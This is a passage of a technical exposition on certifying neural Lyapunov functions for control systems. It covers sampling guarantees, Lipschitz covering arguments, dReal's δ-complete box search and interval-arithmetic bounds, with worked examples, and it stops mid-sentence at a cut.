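The search can do far better than random sampling. If the six-dimensional ball of radius 0.01 sits at the top of a slope that covers a thousandth of the domain, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand random starts lands on the slope. But if L is flat or falls towards the ball everywhere except right next to it, the search does little better than random sampling. A failed search therefore doesn't bound the size of the violating set or prove that it is empty.

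Better optimisers do not remove this limit. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues present Hyperlyve as a sound and complete verifier, and its positivity check at the corners of the pieces does cover every state. But for the decrease condition, the implementation samples points in each piece and runs local searches from them. The optimiser is guaranteed to find the true maximum only as the sample density goes to infinity. With finitely many samples, a "verified" result for a general nonlinear system means only that a thorough search found no violation. The paper leaves replacing this search with a formal method to future work.

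### Bounding the violating share

Random samples do support a weaker claim with a precise meaning. If the violating share is p, the chance that N independent samples are all clean is at most e^(−pN). This falls below β once p exceeds ln(1/β)/N. So if all N samples are clean, one can state with confidence 1 − β that

p ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

For a million samples and β = 0.001, the bound is about 7 in a million. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two parameters in such guarantees. The violation parameter bounds the probability that a new state breaks the condition. The confidence parameter bounds the probability that an unlucky draw of samples makes the first bound wrong, but neither parameter is the probability that V is a Lyapunov function.

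The bound looks the same in every dimension, but the size of flaw it allows does not. For a million clean samples from [−1, 1]ⁿ and β = 0.001:

<br>

| State variables | Chance that the samples hit a violating ball of radius 0.01 | Largest violating ball the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost certain | radius 0.003 |
| 4 | 3 in 1,000 | radius 0.07 |
| 6 | 8 in 100 million | radius 0.21 |

<br>

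The calculation also assumes that the candidate V was fixed before the samples were drawn. Training samples break this assumption because training adjusts V until it passes at those states. For the system dx/dt = −x on [−1, 1], V must rise with distance from the origin to satisfy the decrease condition. A V that rises steeply in a tiny interval around each training sample and falls gently everywhere else would pass at every training sample but violate the condition almost everywhere. Checking V at fresh samples would quickly reveal the violations.

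Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests up to 100 candidates, each on fresh samples, and keeps the first that passes, there are up to 100 chances for a bad candidate to pass by luck. Replacing β with β/100 corrects for this and raises the bound in the example from 6.9 to 11.5 in a million. Failed test states added to the training set can no longer serve as test states.

### Why rare violations can still matter

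Even a violating share of exactly zero does not prove stability. Consider

dx/dt = −x(x − 0.5)² on [−1, 1], with V = x².

The Lie derivative is −2x²(x − 0.5)², which is negative everywhere except at 0 and at 0.5, a second equilibrium. Any trajectory that starts above 0.5 converges to 0.5, so a quarter of the domain lies outside the origin's region of attraction. A uniform sample hits 0.5 with probability zero, so this candidate passes random tests of any size.

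The Lyapunov risk that Chang and colleagues minimise in training doesn't detect the problem either. It is zero here, even as an exact average over the whole domain, because L is never positive. The falsification constraint does detect the problem, because it includes points where L(x) ≥ 0 and x = 0.5 is a solution.

The share p does not measure how many trajectories end up in the violating set, which is what matters. Trajectories can often go around a bad point in higher dimensions, which is impossible in one dimension. But even in the plane, an attracting equilibrium is a single point that can draw in trajectories from a large area.

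### Published statistical guarantees

Some methods give a guarantee from the training samples themselves and pay for it with a larger number of samples. The scenario approach replaces a condition on every state with the same condition at N random states, and then solves an optimisation problem under those N constraints. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies it to neural certificates for systems with random disturbances. After ordinary training, a linear program sets some of the weights. If the program adjusts d variables, a violating share of at most p with confidence 1 − β requires

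N ≥ 2·(ln(1/β) + d)/p.

For p = 0.1%, β = 0.001 and d = 100, this is about 214,000 samples. Testing a finished candidate on fresh samples would take about 6,900. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the constraints are also satisfied in the small leftover set. Its final bound on the system's behaviour holds if they are.

The penalty nearly disappears when the samples determine only one number. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, uses the scenario approach with a single variable. *RKHS method for computing Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) uses a version of this approach for nonconvex problems to validate a finished Lyapunov candidate.

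Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, use whole trajectories instead of single states. They draw n random starting states, observe the resulting trajectories and look for a V that meets the decrease condition along all of them with some margin. With high confidence, the probability that V fails somewhere along a new trajectory is at most of order k/n, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the effective number of parameters. The bound worsens as the margin shrinks. It covers neural networks with smooth activations, but k grows with network size, so a large network needs very many trajectories for the bound to be useful.

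Boffi and colleagues therefore relied on testing in their main robotics experiment. A simulated four-legged robot received a random push, and a hand-tuned controller brought it back to standing. After training on 50,000 trajectories, they tested V on 10,000 new ones, counting a trajectory as a failure if V did not decrease as required at even one of the 199 steps. Over 30 runs, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11%, with 99% confidence. When they had to take the test trajectories out of the original 50,000, the median bound was 1.99%. If there had been no failures in 10,000 tests, the bound would have been about 0.05%, so the learned functions did fail on some trajectories.

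The paper also derives a result without probabilities from a small failure rate, assuming that trajectories that start close together stay close. V then decreases at a slightly reduced rate everywhere except near the edge of the domain and in a ball around the origin. Shrinking that ball to radius ζ takes on the order of k/ζ^(2n) trajectories, where n is now the number of state variables. For ζ = 0.1, this is 10,000·k in two dimensions and 10¹²·k in six, ignoring constants. Boffi and colleagues call this exponential growth unavoidable without more structure. The assumption about nearby trajectories is also stronger than Lyapunov stability, so the theorem is more useful for judging the quality of V than for proving that the system is stable.

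### When samples amount to a proof

Finitely many samples can rule out every violation if L cannot change too quickly between them. A function g has Lipschitz constant K on a domain if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain.

K is thus a limit on how steep g can be. Suppose K is known for the Lie derivative. Cut the domain into cubes of side h and evaluate L at the centre of each. The points of a cube furthest from its centre are the corners, at a distance of h√n/2. If L is at most −m at every centre, then every state x satisfies

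L(x) ≤ −m + K·h·√n/2.

The right-hand side is negative when K·h·√n/2 < m, so the decrease condition then holds everywhere. The same argument, with the Lipschitz constant and margin of V, proves that V is positive. The argument cannot extend all the way to the origin, because V and L are both zero there and the margin disappears.

The domain [−1, 1]ⁿ needs about (K√n/m)ⁿ cubes, so the amount of computation depends on the ratio of K to m. For K = 10 and a margin of 0.01, that is 2 million cubes in two dimensions, which is trivial to compute. In six dimensions it is about 2·10²⁰, which would take nearly 7,000 years at a billion evaluations per second. A margin of 0.1 would cut this to about two and a half days. Rescaling V does not help, because multiplying V by 10 multiplies both K and m by 10.

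The cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x² is small enough to check this way by hand. On [−0.9, 0.9] with |x| ≥ 0.1, the margin is 0.0198 and L has a Lipschitz constant of 2.232. The spacing must be below 0.0177, so 46 samples on each side of the origin are enough. Those 92 evaluations prove the decrease condition for every state in the two intervals.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, applied this argument to a discrete-time system. They required the change in V over one step to be below −K·τ at a finite set of points, where τ measures how densely the points cover the domain. The network's design guaranteed positivity, so they only had to check the decrease. They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, which falls over if it starts too far from upright. The sublevel set they certified covered most of the true region of attraction,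 and more of it than the sets certified with a quadratic or a sum-of-squares candidate.

Chang and colleagues understate this work when they describe it as validating the conditions "in relaxed forms through sampling". The condition checked at the samples is stricter than the original, and with a correct Lipschitz constant K the check is a proof. But the steepest slope between any two samples cannot exceed the true constant and may be lower, so a K estimated from samples supports only a claim about those samples.

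### Placing samples where the margin is small

An even grid is wasteful because its spacing has to be fine enough for the part of the domain where L is closest to zero. If L(x) = −a at a sample, then L is negative at every state within a/K of it, so samples with a larger margin a cover a wider region. In the cubic example, L is about −0.497 at x = 0.68, so that sample covers 0.46 to 0.9. Further samples at 0.36, 0.22, 0.158, 0.123 and 0.101 cover the rest down to 0.1. With their mirror images, this takes 12 samples, while the even grid takes 92.

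*Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (Bobiti and Lazar, 2016) automates this kind of refinement. The method places a sample in each box of the domain and uses the gradient there, together with a bound on the second derivatives, to bound how far the function can change inside the box. If the margin at the sample exceeds the possible change, the box passes. Otherwise the method splits the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. Each box has its own bound, so one steep region does not force a fine grid everywhere, and processors can check boxes in parallel. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension. The second-derivative bounds also require a formula for the dynamics, which makes the method similar to dReal's box-splitting search.

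A more recent method needs no such formula. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, assume only that they can evaluate f at any chosen state and know a Lipschitz constant K for it. Their candidates are quadratic functions, not networks, but the sampling argument does not depend on that. If y is the value of f at a sample s, then at any other state x

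L(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · y + ‖∇V(x)‖·K·‖x − s‖.

The right-hand side contains no unknown function. The method divides the domain into triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) with samples at the corners. For each triangle, dReal looks for a state where the bounds from all the corners are zero or more. If there is none, the triangle passes. If dReal finds such a state, the method evaluates f there. If the true L is also zero or more, the state refutes the candidate. Otherwise, the method uses the state as a new sample to divide the triangle further.

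On the Van der Pol oscillator, this took fewer than 500 samples, compared with 9 million for an earlier method that used an even grid. The largest triangle in the final division was about 25 times as wide as the smallest. On an inverted pendulum with a neural controller that reacts very sharply, where K was around 10,000, the method stopped after 78,182 samples without proving or refuting the candidate. Hsieh and colleagues then used dReal with the actual equations to prove that the candidate was a Lyapunov function. So a failed covering argument does not show that V is invalid, since K may be too large for the available samples. For one three-dimensional polynomial system, the method exceeded the limit of 500,000 samples even on the smallest domain they tried.

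Training can make such proofs easier by limiting K and enlarging the margin. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances by more than a set amount, which gives a known Lipschitz constant for V. L contains the gradient of V, so the steepness of L also depends on V's second derivatives, which they bound too. Their loss penalizes any sample where V is not positive, or L not negative, by a fixed amount, to leave some room for V and L to change between samples.

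### Sampling as a first screen

Sampling is useful even when it cannot prove that V is a Lyapunov function. It needs only values of f, so it works with a physics simulator or a controller whose formula is too large for a solver. It also finds violations fastest when a candidate is bad, as most are early in training. If a tenth of the domain violates the conditions, the probability that 100 random samples miss every violation is about 3 in 100,000. Barring rounding error, a violation at any sampled state proves that V is not a Lyapunov function on that domain.

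Li and colleagues train in two stages. The first uses samples to produce a controller and a candidate that work for almost all starting states. They state that no certificate is possible at this stage, because random samples typically do not establish a condition over a continuous domain. In the second stage, the gradient search looks for violations and training removes them. They run a formal verifier, which in their case computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output, only after the search has found nothing new for a set number of rounds. This computationally demanding check is therefore used only on candidates for which any remaining violations are too small or too isolated for the search to find.

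## How dReal decides the constraint

Real arithmetic with sine is undecidable, so dReal cannot exactly decide every formula it accepts. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid this problem by requiring finite bounds on every variable and allowing an error in one direction, up to a tolerance δ that the user sets.

The undecidability proof needs whole numbers of any size, so it does not apply to bounded domains. But in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) left open whether bounded formulas with sine are decidable, and thought it plausible that they are not.

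### Loosening the formula

The tolerance enters through a second formula, the δ-weakening. To build it, move everything in each equation or inequality to the left, so that the right-hand side is zero. Then replace

f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ,

f(x) ≥ 0 with f(x) ≥ −δ,

f(x) > 0 with f(x) > −δ.

An inequality f(x) ≤ 0 is the same as −f(x) ≥ 0, so it becomes f(x) ≤ δ. The words "and" and "or" and the bounds on the variables stay the same. The formula must not contain "not", because loosening an inequality inside a "not" would tighten the formula. This doesn't limit what the formula can express, since "not f(x) > 0" can be written as f(x) ≤ 0.

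The δ-weakening of the falsification constraint is

(x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε − δ) and (V(x) ≤ δ or L(x) ≥ −δ).

Every state that satisfies the original constraint also satisfies the δ-weakened constraint, but some states satisfy only the weakened one. For the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the Lie derivative at x = 0.1 is −0.0198. With δ = 0.05, this state satisfies L(x) ≥ −δ even though V is decreasing there, so it would be a spurious counterexample if the solver returned it. The weakening also shrinks the excluded ball, which disappears once δ reaches ε. This is one reason to keep δ far below ε.

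### Two answers that overlap

A δ-complete procedure always stops and correctly returns one of two answers:

- unsat: no state in the domain satisfies the original formula;
- δ-sat: some state satisfies the δ-weakening.

The two statements can both be true, and the procedure may then return either. For a decrease query on a box of states, the largest value of L on the box determines which answers are correct:

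<br>

| Largest value of L on the box | Lyapunov decrease condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | fails | δ-sat |
| below 0 but at least −δ | holds | unsat or δ-sat |
| below −δ | holds | unsat |

<br>

dReal returns unsat only when the Lyapunov condition holds, so an unsat result proves the condition. According to dReal's documentation, this result involves no numerical approximation. The documentation's example is a slightly modified inequality from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. The inequality contains sine, cosine and arcsine, and dReal returns unsat in under a second.

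δ-sat appears both where the condition fails and where it holds, so it leaves the original question undecided. Cao and colleagues accordingly call it inconclusive. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes the solver as finding a violation when it stops at a small unresolved box, which is more than δ-sat establishes. To confirm a violation, the user can evaluate L at a state in the box that dReal returns.

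When dReal returns δ-sat but no real violation is found, Gao and colleagues suggest trying a smaller δ. This eventually works for a valid candidate. L is continuous and negative on a closed, bounded region that excludes the equilibrium, so its maximum there is −m for some m > 0, and any δ smaller than m rules out δ-sat on a box. However, the user does not know m in advance. If L reaches zero without becoming positive, as at the second equilibrium of dx/dt = −x(x − 0.5)², the answer is δ-sat for every δ.

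Gao and colleagues also argue that a δ-sat answer is useful in itself, because a system that a small perturbation would make unsafe can hardly be regarded as safe in practice. This argument is weaker for Lyapunov functions, because a δ-sat answer may reflect only the scale of V. Dividing V by 100 gives another Lyapunov function for the same system, but in the cubic example it cuts the margin from 0.0198 to 0.000198. With δ = 0.001, unsat is the only correct answer for V, but both unsat and δ-sat are correct for V/100.

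One remedy is to build candidates that satisfy the inequalities with a margin. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, evolve controllers together with Lyapunov-like functions and test them on samples before calling dReal. They require each inequality to hold by at least δ at the samples, which steers the search away from the overlap.

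### Why the loosened problem is decidable

Gao and colleagues' proof uses a grid, much like the Lipschitz argument for sampled states. It needs a modulus of continuity, a rule that gives, for any desired accuracy, how close two states must be for their function values to agree to that accuracy. A Lipschitz constant supplies such a rule. For a decrease query on a box, the procedure is:

1. Choose a grid so fine that every state has a grid point nearby where L differs by less than δ/4.
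2. Compute L at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If any computed value is above −δ/2, return δ-sat. The true value at that point is above −5δ/8, so the point satisfies L ≥ −δ.
4. Otherwise, return unsat. The true value at every grid point is below −3δ/8, so L is below −δ/8 everywhere in the box.

The tolerance δ matters because a finite computation yields only an approximate value, and no approximation can always distinguish zero from a number slightly below it. A sufficiently accurate approximation can, however, always establish at least one of "L is at least −δ somewhere" and "L is negative everywhere", because both statements are true when the maximum of L is at least −δ but below zero.

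The grid shows only that a procedure exists, and dReal does not search a grid. In the cubic example, L has a Lipschitz constant of 2.232 on [0.1, 0.9], so a grid would need about 3,600 points for a single variable at δ = 0.001.

Finite bounds keep the grid finite. Without them, no algorithm can decide every constraint, even with a tolerance, as a version of an example from *δ-Decidability over the Reals* shows. For a given computer program, let a be 2^(1−k) if the program halts after exactly k steps and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for long enough gives a to any desired accuracy. The equation a·x = 1 has a solution exactly when the program halts, even with a tolerance of 0.001, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. But if x must lie between 0 and 1,000, a solution requires a ≥ 0.001, so the program must halt within 10 steps, which is easy to check.

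Gao and colleagues also proved that the δ-decision problem is NP-complete for functions such as polynomials, exp and sin. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true. Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, explains that if a solution exists, a correct guess of a small box around it is quick to confirm, but if none exists, the solver may have to rule out exponentially many boxes. Proving a Lyapunov condition is the slower case because it requires showing that the falsification constraint has no solution.

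The theorem also assumes a fixed list of functions and does not count the computation added by nesting them, which can grow exponentially with the number of levels. A deep network is a nested function, so the theorem does not guarantee that the problem stays in NP as the network gets deeper.

### Searching with boxes

dReal uses interval constraint propagation. It works on whole boxes of states, where a box gives each variable an interval, and needs a way to bound a function over a box. An interval extension of f takes a box and returns an interval that contains f(x) for every x in the box. The rules for arithmetic are simple:

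[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [smallest, largest] of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

To bound an increasing function such as tanh over an interval, the solver only has to evaluate it at the two endpoints. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the computed interval always contains the true range despite rounding error.

If the interval for L over a box lies entirely below zero, no state in the box satisfies L ≥ 0 and the solver can discard the whole box. The solver can also cut off part of a box. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y is in [2, 4], then y² is in [4, 16] and x − y² is in [−15, −2], which does not contain zero. The upper half of the interval for y therefore contains no solution, and the interval shrinks to [0, 2]. Solving the equation for y narrows the interval further. Since y² must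 equal x, which lies in [1, 2], y lies in [1, 1.415].

Discarding or shrinking a box in this way is called pruning, and splitting one is called branching. The search keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole domain:

1. Take a box from the list.
2. Prune it with each constraint in turn until nothing changes. If nothing is left, go to step 5.
3. If the remaining box is wider than a set minimum, split it in two, add both parts to the list and go to step 5.
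4. If it is already smaller than the minimum, stop and return δ-sat with this box.
5. If the list is empty, stop and return unsat. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The minimum width is small enough that no function in the formula changes by more than δ across a box of that width. In step 3, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, test the function's computed range on the box instead of the box's width, and stop splitting when every value in that range is within δ of satisfying the constraint.

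Gao and colleagues give three conditions on the pruning step and argue that the search is δ-complete exactly when all three hold:

- Pruning never enlarges a box. Otherwise the search might never stop.
- Pruning never removes a solution. A step that discarded every box would always lead to unsat, even for formulas with solutions.
- Any box that survives pruning passes the interval test, meaning that the interval computed for the function contains zero. Without this, a solver could shrink [−1, 1] to the single point 1 for the equation x² + 1 = 0 and return it as a solution, although the left-hand side equals 2 there.

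The second condition ensures that an unsat answer is correct, and the third is meant to do the same for δ-sat. The third is not quite enough as stated, though this does not affect unsat. For the constant function f = 1, an interval extension that returned [−10, 10] for every box would meet the definition, and every box would pass the test although f is never near zero. The bounds must also tighten as boxes shrink, as they do in ordinary interval arithmetic. Kong and colleagues replace the third condition with an explicit requirement that every state in a small surviving box come close to satisfying the constraint, and closer as the box gets smaller.

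Pruning handles only constraints joined by "and". The falsification constraint contains an "or", so a SAT solver picks either V(x) ≤ 0 or L(x) ≥ 0 for the box search to test. dReal returns unsat only if the search rules out both.

### The cubic example by hand

The decrease query for the cubic system with V = x² asks for an x in [−0.9, 0.9] with x² ≥ 0.01 and

L(x) = −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ 0.

Splitting the domain at zero lets the constraint x² ≥ 0.01 prune the right half to [0.1, 0.9]. The left half mirrors it and gives the same numbers because L contains only even powers.

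On [0.1, 0.9], the term −2x² lies in [−1.62, −0.02] and 2x⁴ lies in [0.0002, 1.3122]. Adding the upper ends gives 1.292 as an upper bound on L. This is positive, so the box might contain a solution and the solver has to split it. On any box [a, b] to the right of zero, the upper bound is −2a² + 2b⁴. Using no pruning except discarding whole boxes, the search goes as follows:

<br>

| Box | Upper bound on L | Action |
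|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.9] | 1.292 | split |
| [0.1, 0.5] | 0.105 | split |
| [0.1, 0.3] | −0.0038 | discard |
| [0.3, 0.5] | −0.055 | discard |
| [0.5, 0.9] | 0.812 | split |
| [0.5, 0.7] | −0.020 | discard |
| [0.7, 0.9] | 0.332 | split |
| [0.7, 0.8] | −0.161 | discard |
| [0.8, 0.9] | 0.032 | split |
| [0.8, 0.85] | −0.236 | discard |
| [0.85, 0.9] | −0.133 | discard |

<br>

The six discarded boxes cover all of [0.1, 0.9], so dReal returns unsat. An even grid with the Lipschitz constant needed 46 samples for the same interval. The boxes are wide in the middle and narrow near 0.9, where x⁴ changes quickly. The solver found these sizes without a Lipschitz constant.

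If pruning also narrows boxes, no splitting is needed here. Any solution satisfies x⁴ ≥ x². If x ≥ a, then x⁴ ≥ x² ≥ a², so x ≥ √a. If x ≤ b, then x² ≤ x⁴ ≤ b⁴, so x ≤ b². Applying both rules repeatedly narrows [0.1, 0.9] to [0.316, 0.81] and then to [0.562, 0.657]. In the third round, x would have to be at least 0.749 and at most 0.431, so the box is empty.

If the domain extends to 1.2, the same rules raise the lower end through 0.316, 0.562 and 0.750 towards 1, but the upper end stays at 1.2 because 1.2² is larger. The box shrinks towards [1, 1.2], which is the set of solutions. The solver then splits this box until one part is small enough to return as δ-sat.

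### Repeated variables and loose bounds

The upper bound of 1.292 is far too high, since L never exceeds −0.0198 on [0.1, 0.9]. The bound combines the value of −2x² at x = 0.1 with the value of 2x⁴ at x = 0.9, but no single x gives both values. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. For example, it evaluates x − x over [1, 2] as [−1, 1] instead of 0. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) calls this dependency problem a huge stumbling block for interval arithmetic.

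How loose the bounds are depends on how the user writes the formula. These four expressions all equal L:

<br>

| Expression for L | Computed range on [0.1, 0.9] |
|---|---|
| 2x · (−x + x³) | −1.618 to 1.132 |
| −2x² + 2x⁴ | −1.620 to 1.292 |
| −2x²(1 − x²) | −1.604 to −0.0038 |
| 2(x² − ½)² − ½ | −0.5 to −0.0198 |

<br>

The first line comes from multiplying the gradient by f, as in the chain rule. The solver has to do more work with either of the first two forms. With the factored form, it can decide the query in one step, because x² and 1 − x² are both positive throughout the box and so is their product. In the last form, x occurs only once, so the computed range is exact. Finding such a form by hand is usually impossible for a complicated V, but it is often possible to factor f.

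Factoring f also helps with the two-neuron network from earlier, V(x) = 1.5232 − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1). Its Lie derivative is (tanh²(x + 1) − tanh²(x − 1)) · (x³ − x). On [0.1, 0.9], the computed upper bound on this derivative is 0.57. Writing the last factor as x(x² − 1) lowers the bound to −0.0024, which settles the decrease query in one step.

The positivity query for the same network has no such shortcut. Because tanh is increasing, dReal computes each neuron's range exactly, but it then adds the ranges as if the two neurons varied independently. Over [0.1, 0.9], this gives a lower bound of −0.15 on V, although V is never below 0.0064 there. Next to the excluded ball, the bound becomes positive only when the box is narrower than about 0.018, which takes six halvings of the interval.

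Larger networks make this worse because every neuron in a layer depends on the same inputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives a small example in which interval arithmetic computes an upper bound of 22 on the output. Reaching 22 would require one hidden neuron to output 27 while the other outputs 5, which no input can cause. The output simplifies to x + 2y, which actually ranges from 6 to 16. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the computed intervals tend to grow with the number of layers, since each layer takes the previous layer's loose intervals as input. Experiments with image classifiers in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) suggest that extra width loosens the bounds less than extra depth.

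The decrease query also needs bounds on the network's gradient, where the same problem occurs. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network that subtracts a ReLU neuron from an identical one, so its output is always zero. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere, but at the kink the chain rule gives the range [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. A Lie derivative also multiplies each neuron's contribution by f(x), so x appears again.

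The mean value form can give tighter bounds than bounding each term separately. It takes the function's value at one point of the box and adds a bound on its slope times the distance from that point. For −2x² + 2x⁴ on [0.7, 0.9], starting from the midpoint, it gives an upper bound of −0.158 instead of 0.332, so the solver would not have to split this box. On [0.1, 0.3], however, its upper bound is looser, at 0.042 instead of −0.0038. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among more elaborate methods. For example, linear bounds keep some of the relation between neurons, while polynomial Taylor models are tighter but take longer to compute. dReal has an optional pruning step that uses polytopes, which are regions with flat sides that need not line up with the axes.

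Loose bounds never make an unsat answer wrong, because the computed interval always contains the true range. They only make the solver split more boxes, but in several dimensions the number of boxes can grow so large that the search does not finish in a reasonable time.

### What δ changes

The hand search never used δ. The solver discarded each box because L was negative throughout it, which is a fact about the original formula. The tolerance δ only determines when the solver may stop splitting a box that it cannot discard. Chang and colleagues therefore note that the choice of δ does not affect the guarantee.

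Suppose δ is 0.5 in the cubic example. On the box [0.1, 0.5], bounding L term by term shows that it lies between −0.4998 and 0.105. Every state in the box therefore satisfies L ≥ −0.5, so under Kong and colleagues' rule the solver may stop and return δ-sat, even though the candidate is valid. With δ = 0.001, the solver has to continue, and it returns unsat.

Reducing δ therefore gives fewer spurious counterexamples, but the solver can take much longer because it must keep splitting boxes it can't yet discard. In n dimensions, halving the minimum width can multiply the number of smallest boxes by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables and 64 for six. The solver spends the extra time only in regions where V or L is close to zero or the interval bounds are loose. If it can discard every box early, reducing δ adds almost no time.

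The search can therefore start with a large δ. An unsat answer at δ = 0.1 proves as much as one at dReal's default of 0.001, and only a δ-sat answer gives a reason to repeat the search with a smaller value. This assumes that dReal works as designed. Where that assumption needs checking, *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) shows how to turn an unsat answer into a proof that a separate program can validate.

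### Searching for V directly

So far V has been fixed and the solver has searched only over states. We can also search for V itself by looking for parameters p that make the Lyapunov conditions hold for every state x. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* had already proved that a δ-complete procedure exists for such formulas, and for any bounded formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Kong and colleagues built a practical version on top of dReal.

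The search splits boxes of parameters and uses individual states to prune them. For the cubic system with V = x² − c·x⁴ and an unknown c between 0 and 2, the decrease condition holds at a state x exactly when c < 1/(2x²). If the solver finds that c = 1.5 fails at x = 0.6, it can shrink the box [0, 2] to values below 1.389, because every acceptable c must satisfy the condition at that state. The solver then looks for another failing pair of c and x, and it stops pruning when none remains.

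Some states prune more than others, so Kong and colleagues improve each counterexample with a local optimiser, which moves the state to where the violation is larger. In this example, following L uphill from x = 0.6 with c = 1.5 leads to x = 0.859, where the condition restricts c to values below 0.677. The true limit is 0.617, set by x = 0.9. On one of their optimisation benchmarks, this step reduced the running time from 8.2 seconds to 0.19 seconds, although a few other problems took longer with it.

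Spurious counterexamples are more harmful here than in an ordinary check. If the condition holds at the returned state, that state may not rule out any parameters, and pruning stalls. The solver might then keep splitting until it reaches a tiny parameter box, and return that box even though its parameters are wrong. Kong and colleagues prevent this by requiring a counterexample to violate the condition by a set amount, 0.99δ in their experiments, and searching for it with a smaller tolerance, 0.98δ. Any state this search returns is then a real violation.

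In an ordinary check, the user hopes for unsat, which is exact, but here the user wants dReal to find a V, so the hoped-for answer is δ-sat. That answer guarantees only that V satisfies the loosened conditions. To address this, the user can require a margin larger than δ from the start or run an ordinary falsification check on the resulting V.

Kong and colleagues took the first course for a damped pendulum. They required V above 0.5 and L below −0.5, with δ = 0.05, for states between 0.1 and 1 from the origin. After 44 seconds, the solver returned

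V = 40.6843·x₁x₂ + 35.6870·x₁² + 84.3906·x₂².

Their other example was the damped Mathieu system, whose equations change with time:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)·x₁.

This query included no margin and took 27 seconds. Because dReal requires bounds on every variable, the query also restricted the time t to between 0.1 and 1, which left other times unchecked. The V it produced decreases during that period, but not always afterwards. At t = π/2, its Lie derivative at the state (−0.27, 0.5) is about +0.39, so this V does not prove that the system is stable.

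Both functions had only three unknown parameters. A tanh network with two inputs and six hidden neurons has 25, and splitting each parameter's interval once would produce about 34 million boxes. Gradient descent is therefore still used to find the weights of neural candidates.

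## The neighbourhood of the equilibrium left out of the check

Every falsification constraint so far has excluded a ball around the origin. Excluding the ball makes the check possible, but an unsat answer then gives no information about the states inside it. Asymptotic stability depends on those states because its definition concerns trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

### Why the solver needs the ball

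V(0) must be zero, and L(0) is zero because f(0) is zero, so both Lyapunov inequalities become equalities at the origin. Lyapunov's theorem therefore requires them only for x ≠ 0, but the δ-weakened form of that condition no longer excludes the origin. In one dimension, x ≠ 0 means "x > 0 or x < 0", which weakens to "x > −δ or x < δ", and the origin satisfies this. The origin also satisfies V(x) ≤ δ and L(x) ≥ −δ for every positive δ, so δ-sat is always a correct answer, however good the candidate is.

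The box search has the same problem. For the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the upper bound on L over a box [a, b] was −2a² + 2b⁴. If the box touches the origin, a is zero and the bound is 2b⁴, which is positive for every b > 0. However many times the solver halves this box, it can't discard the piece that touches the origin.

States close to the origin are difficult to check too. A smooth V has its minimum at the origin, so V and the size of L usually scale with the square of the distance from it. At a tenth of the distance, the margin is about a hundredth as large.

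### How small δ has to be

In the cubic example with ε = 0.01, the excluded ball has radius 0.1. At its edge, V is 0.01 and L is −0.0198. The safe limits on δ are smaller than 0.01 for the positivity query and 0.0198 for the decrease query, because the weakening also loosens the constraint that keeps the search out of the ball.

The weakened positivity query is

x² ≥ 0.01 − δ and x² ≤ δ.

Some x satisfies both parts as soon as 0.01 − δ ≤ δ, which means δ ≥ 0.005. The weakened decrease query is

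x² ≥ 0.01 − δ and −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ −δ.

The state most likely to satisfy it lies on the edge of the shrunken ball, where x² = 0.01 − δ. Substituting this gives 2(0.01 − δ)(0.99 + δ) ≤ δ, which holds from about δ = 0.0067. dReal must therefore return unsat for both queries when δ is below 0.005. Above that value, it may return δ-sat even though the candidate is valid.

The same calculation works for other candidates. Suppose that near the ball V is about p·‖x‖² and L is about −q·‖x‖², and that the margins elsewhere exceed δ. Then δ-sat is impossible if

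δ < p·ε/(1 + p) for positivity and δ < q·ε/(1 + q) for the decrease.

In the example, p is 1 and q is about 2. Dividing V by 100 reduces them to 0.01 and about 0.02, and lowers the limit on δ from 0.005 to about 0.0001.

Shrinking the ball therefore requires a much smaller δ. Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 makes ε a hundred times smaller, so δ must be below 0.00005. With dReal's default δ of 0.001, the radius must be more than about 0.045 to rule out δ-sat in this example.

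### What the excluded ball can hide

Consider the system

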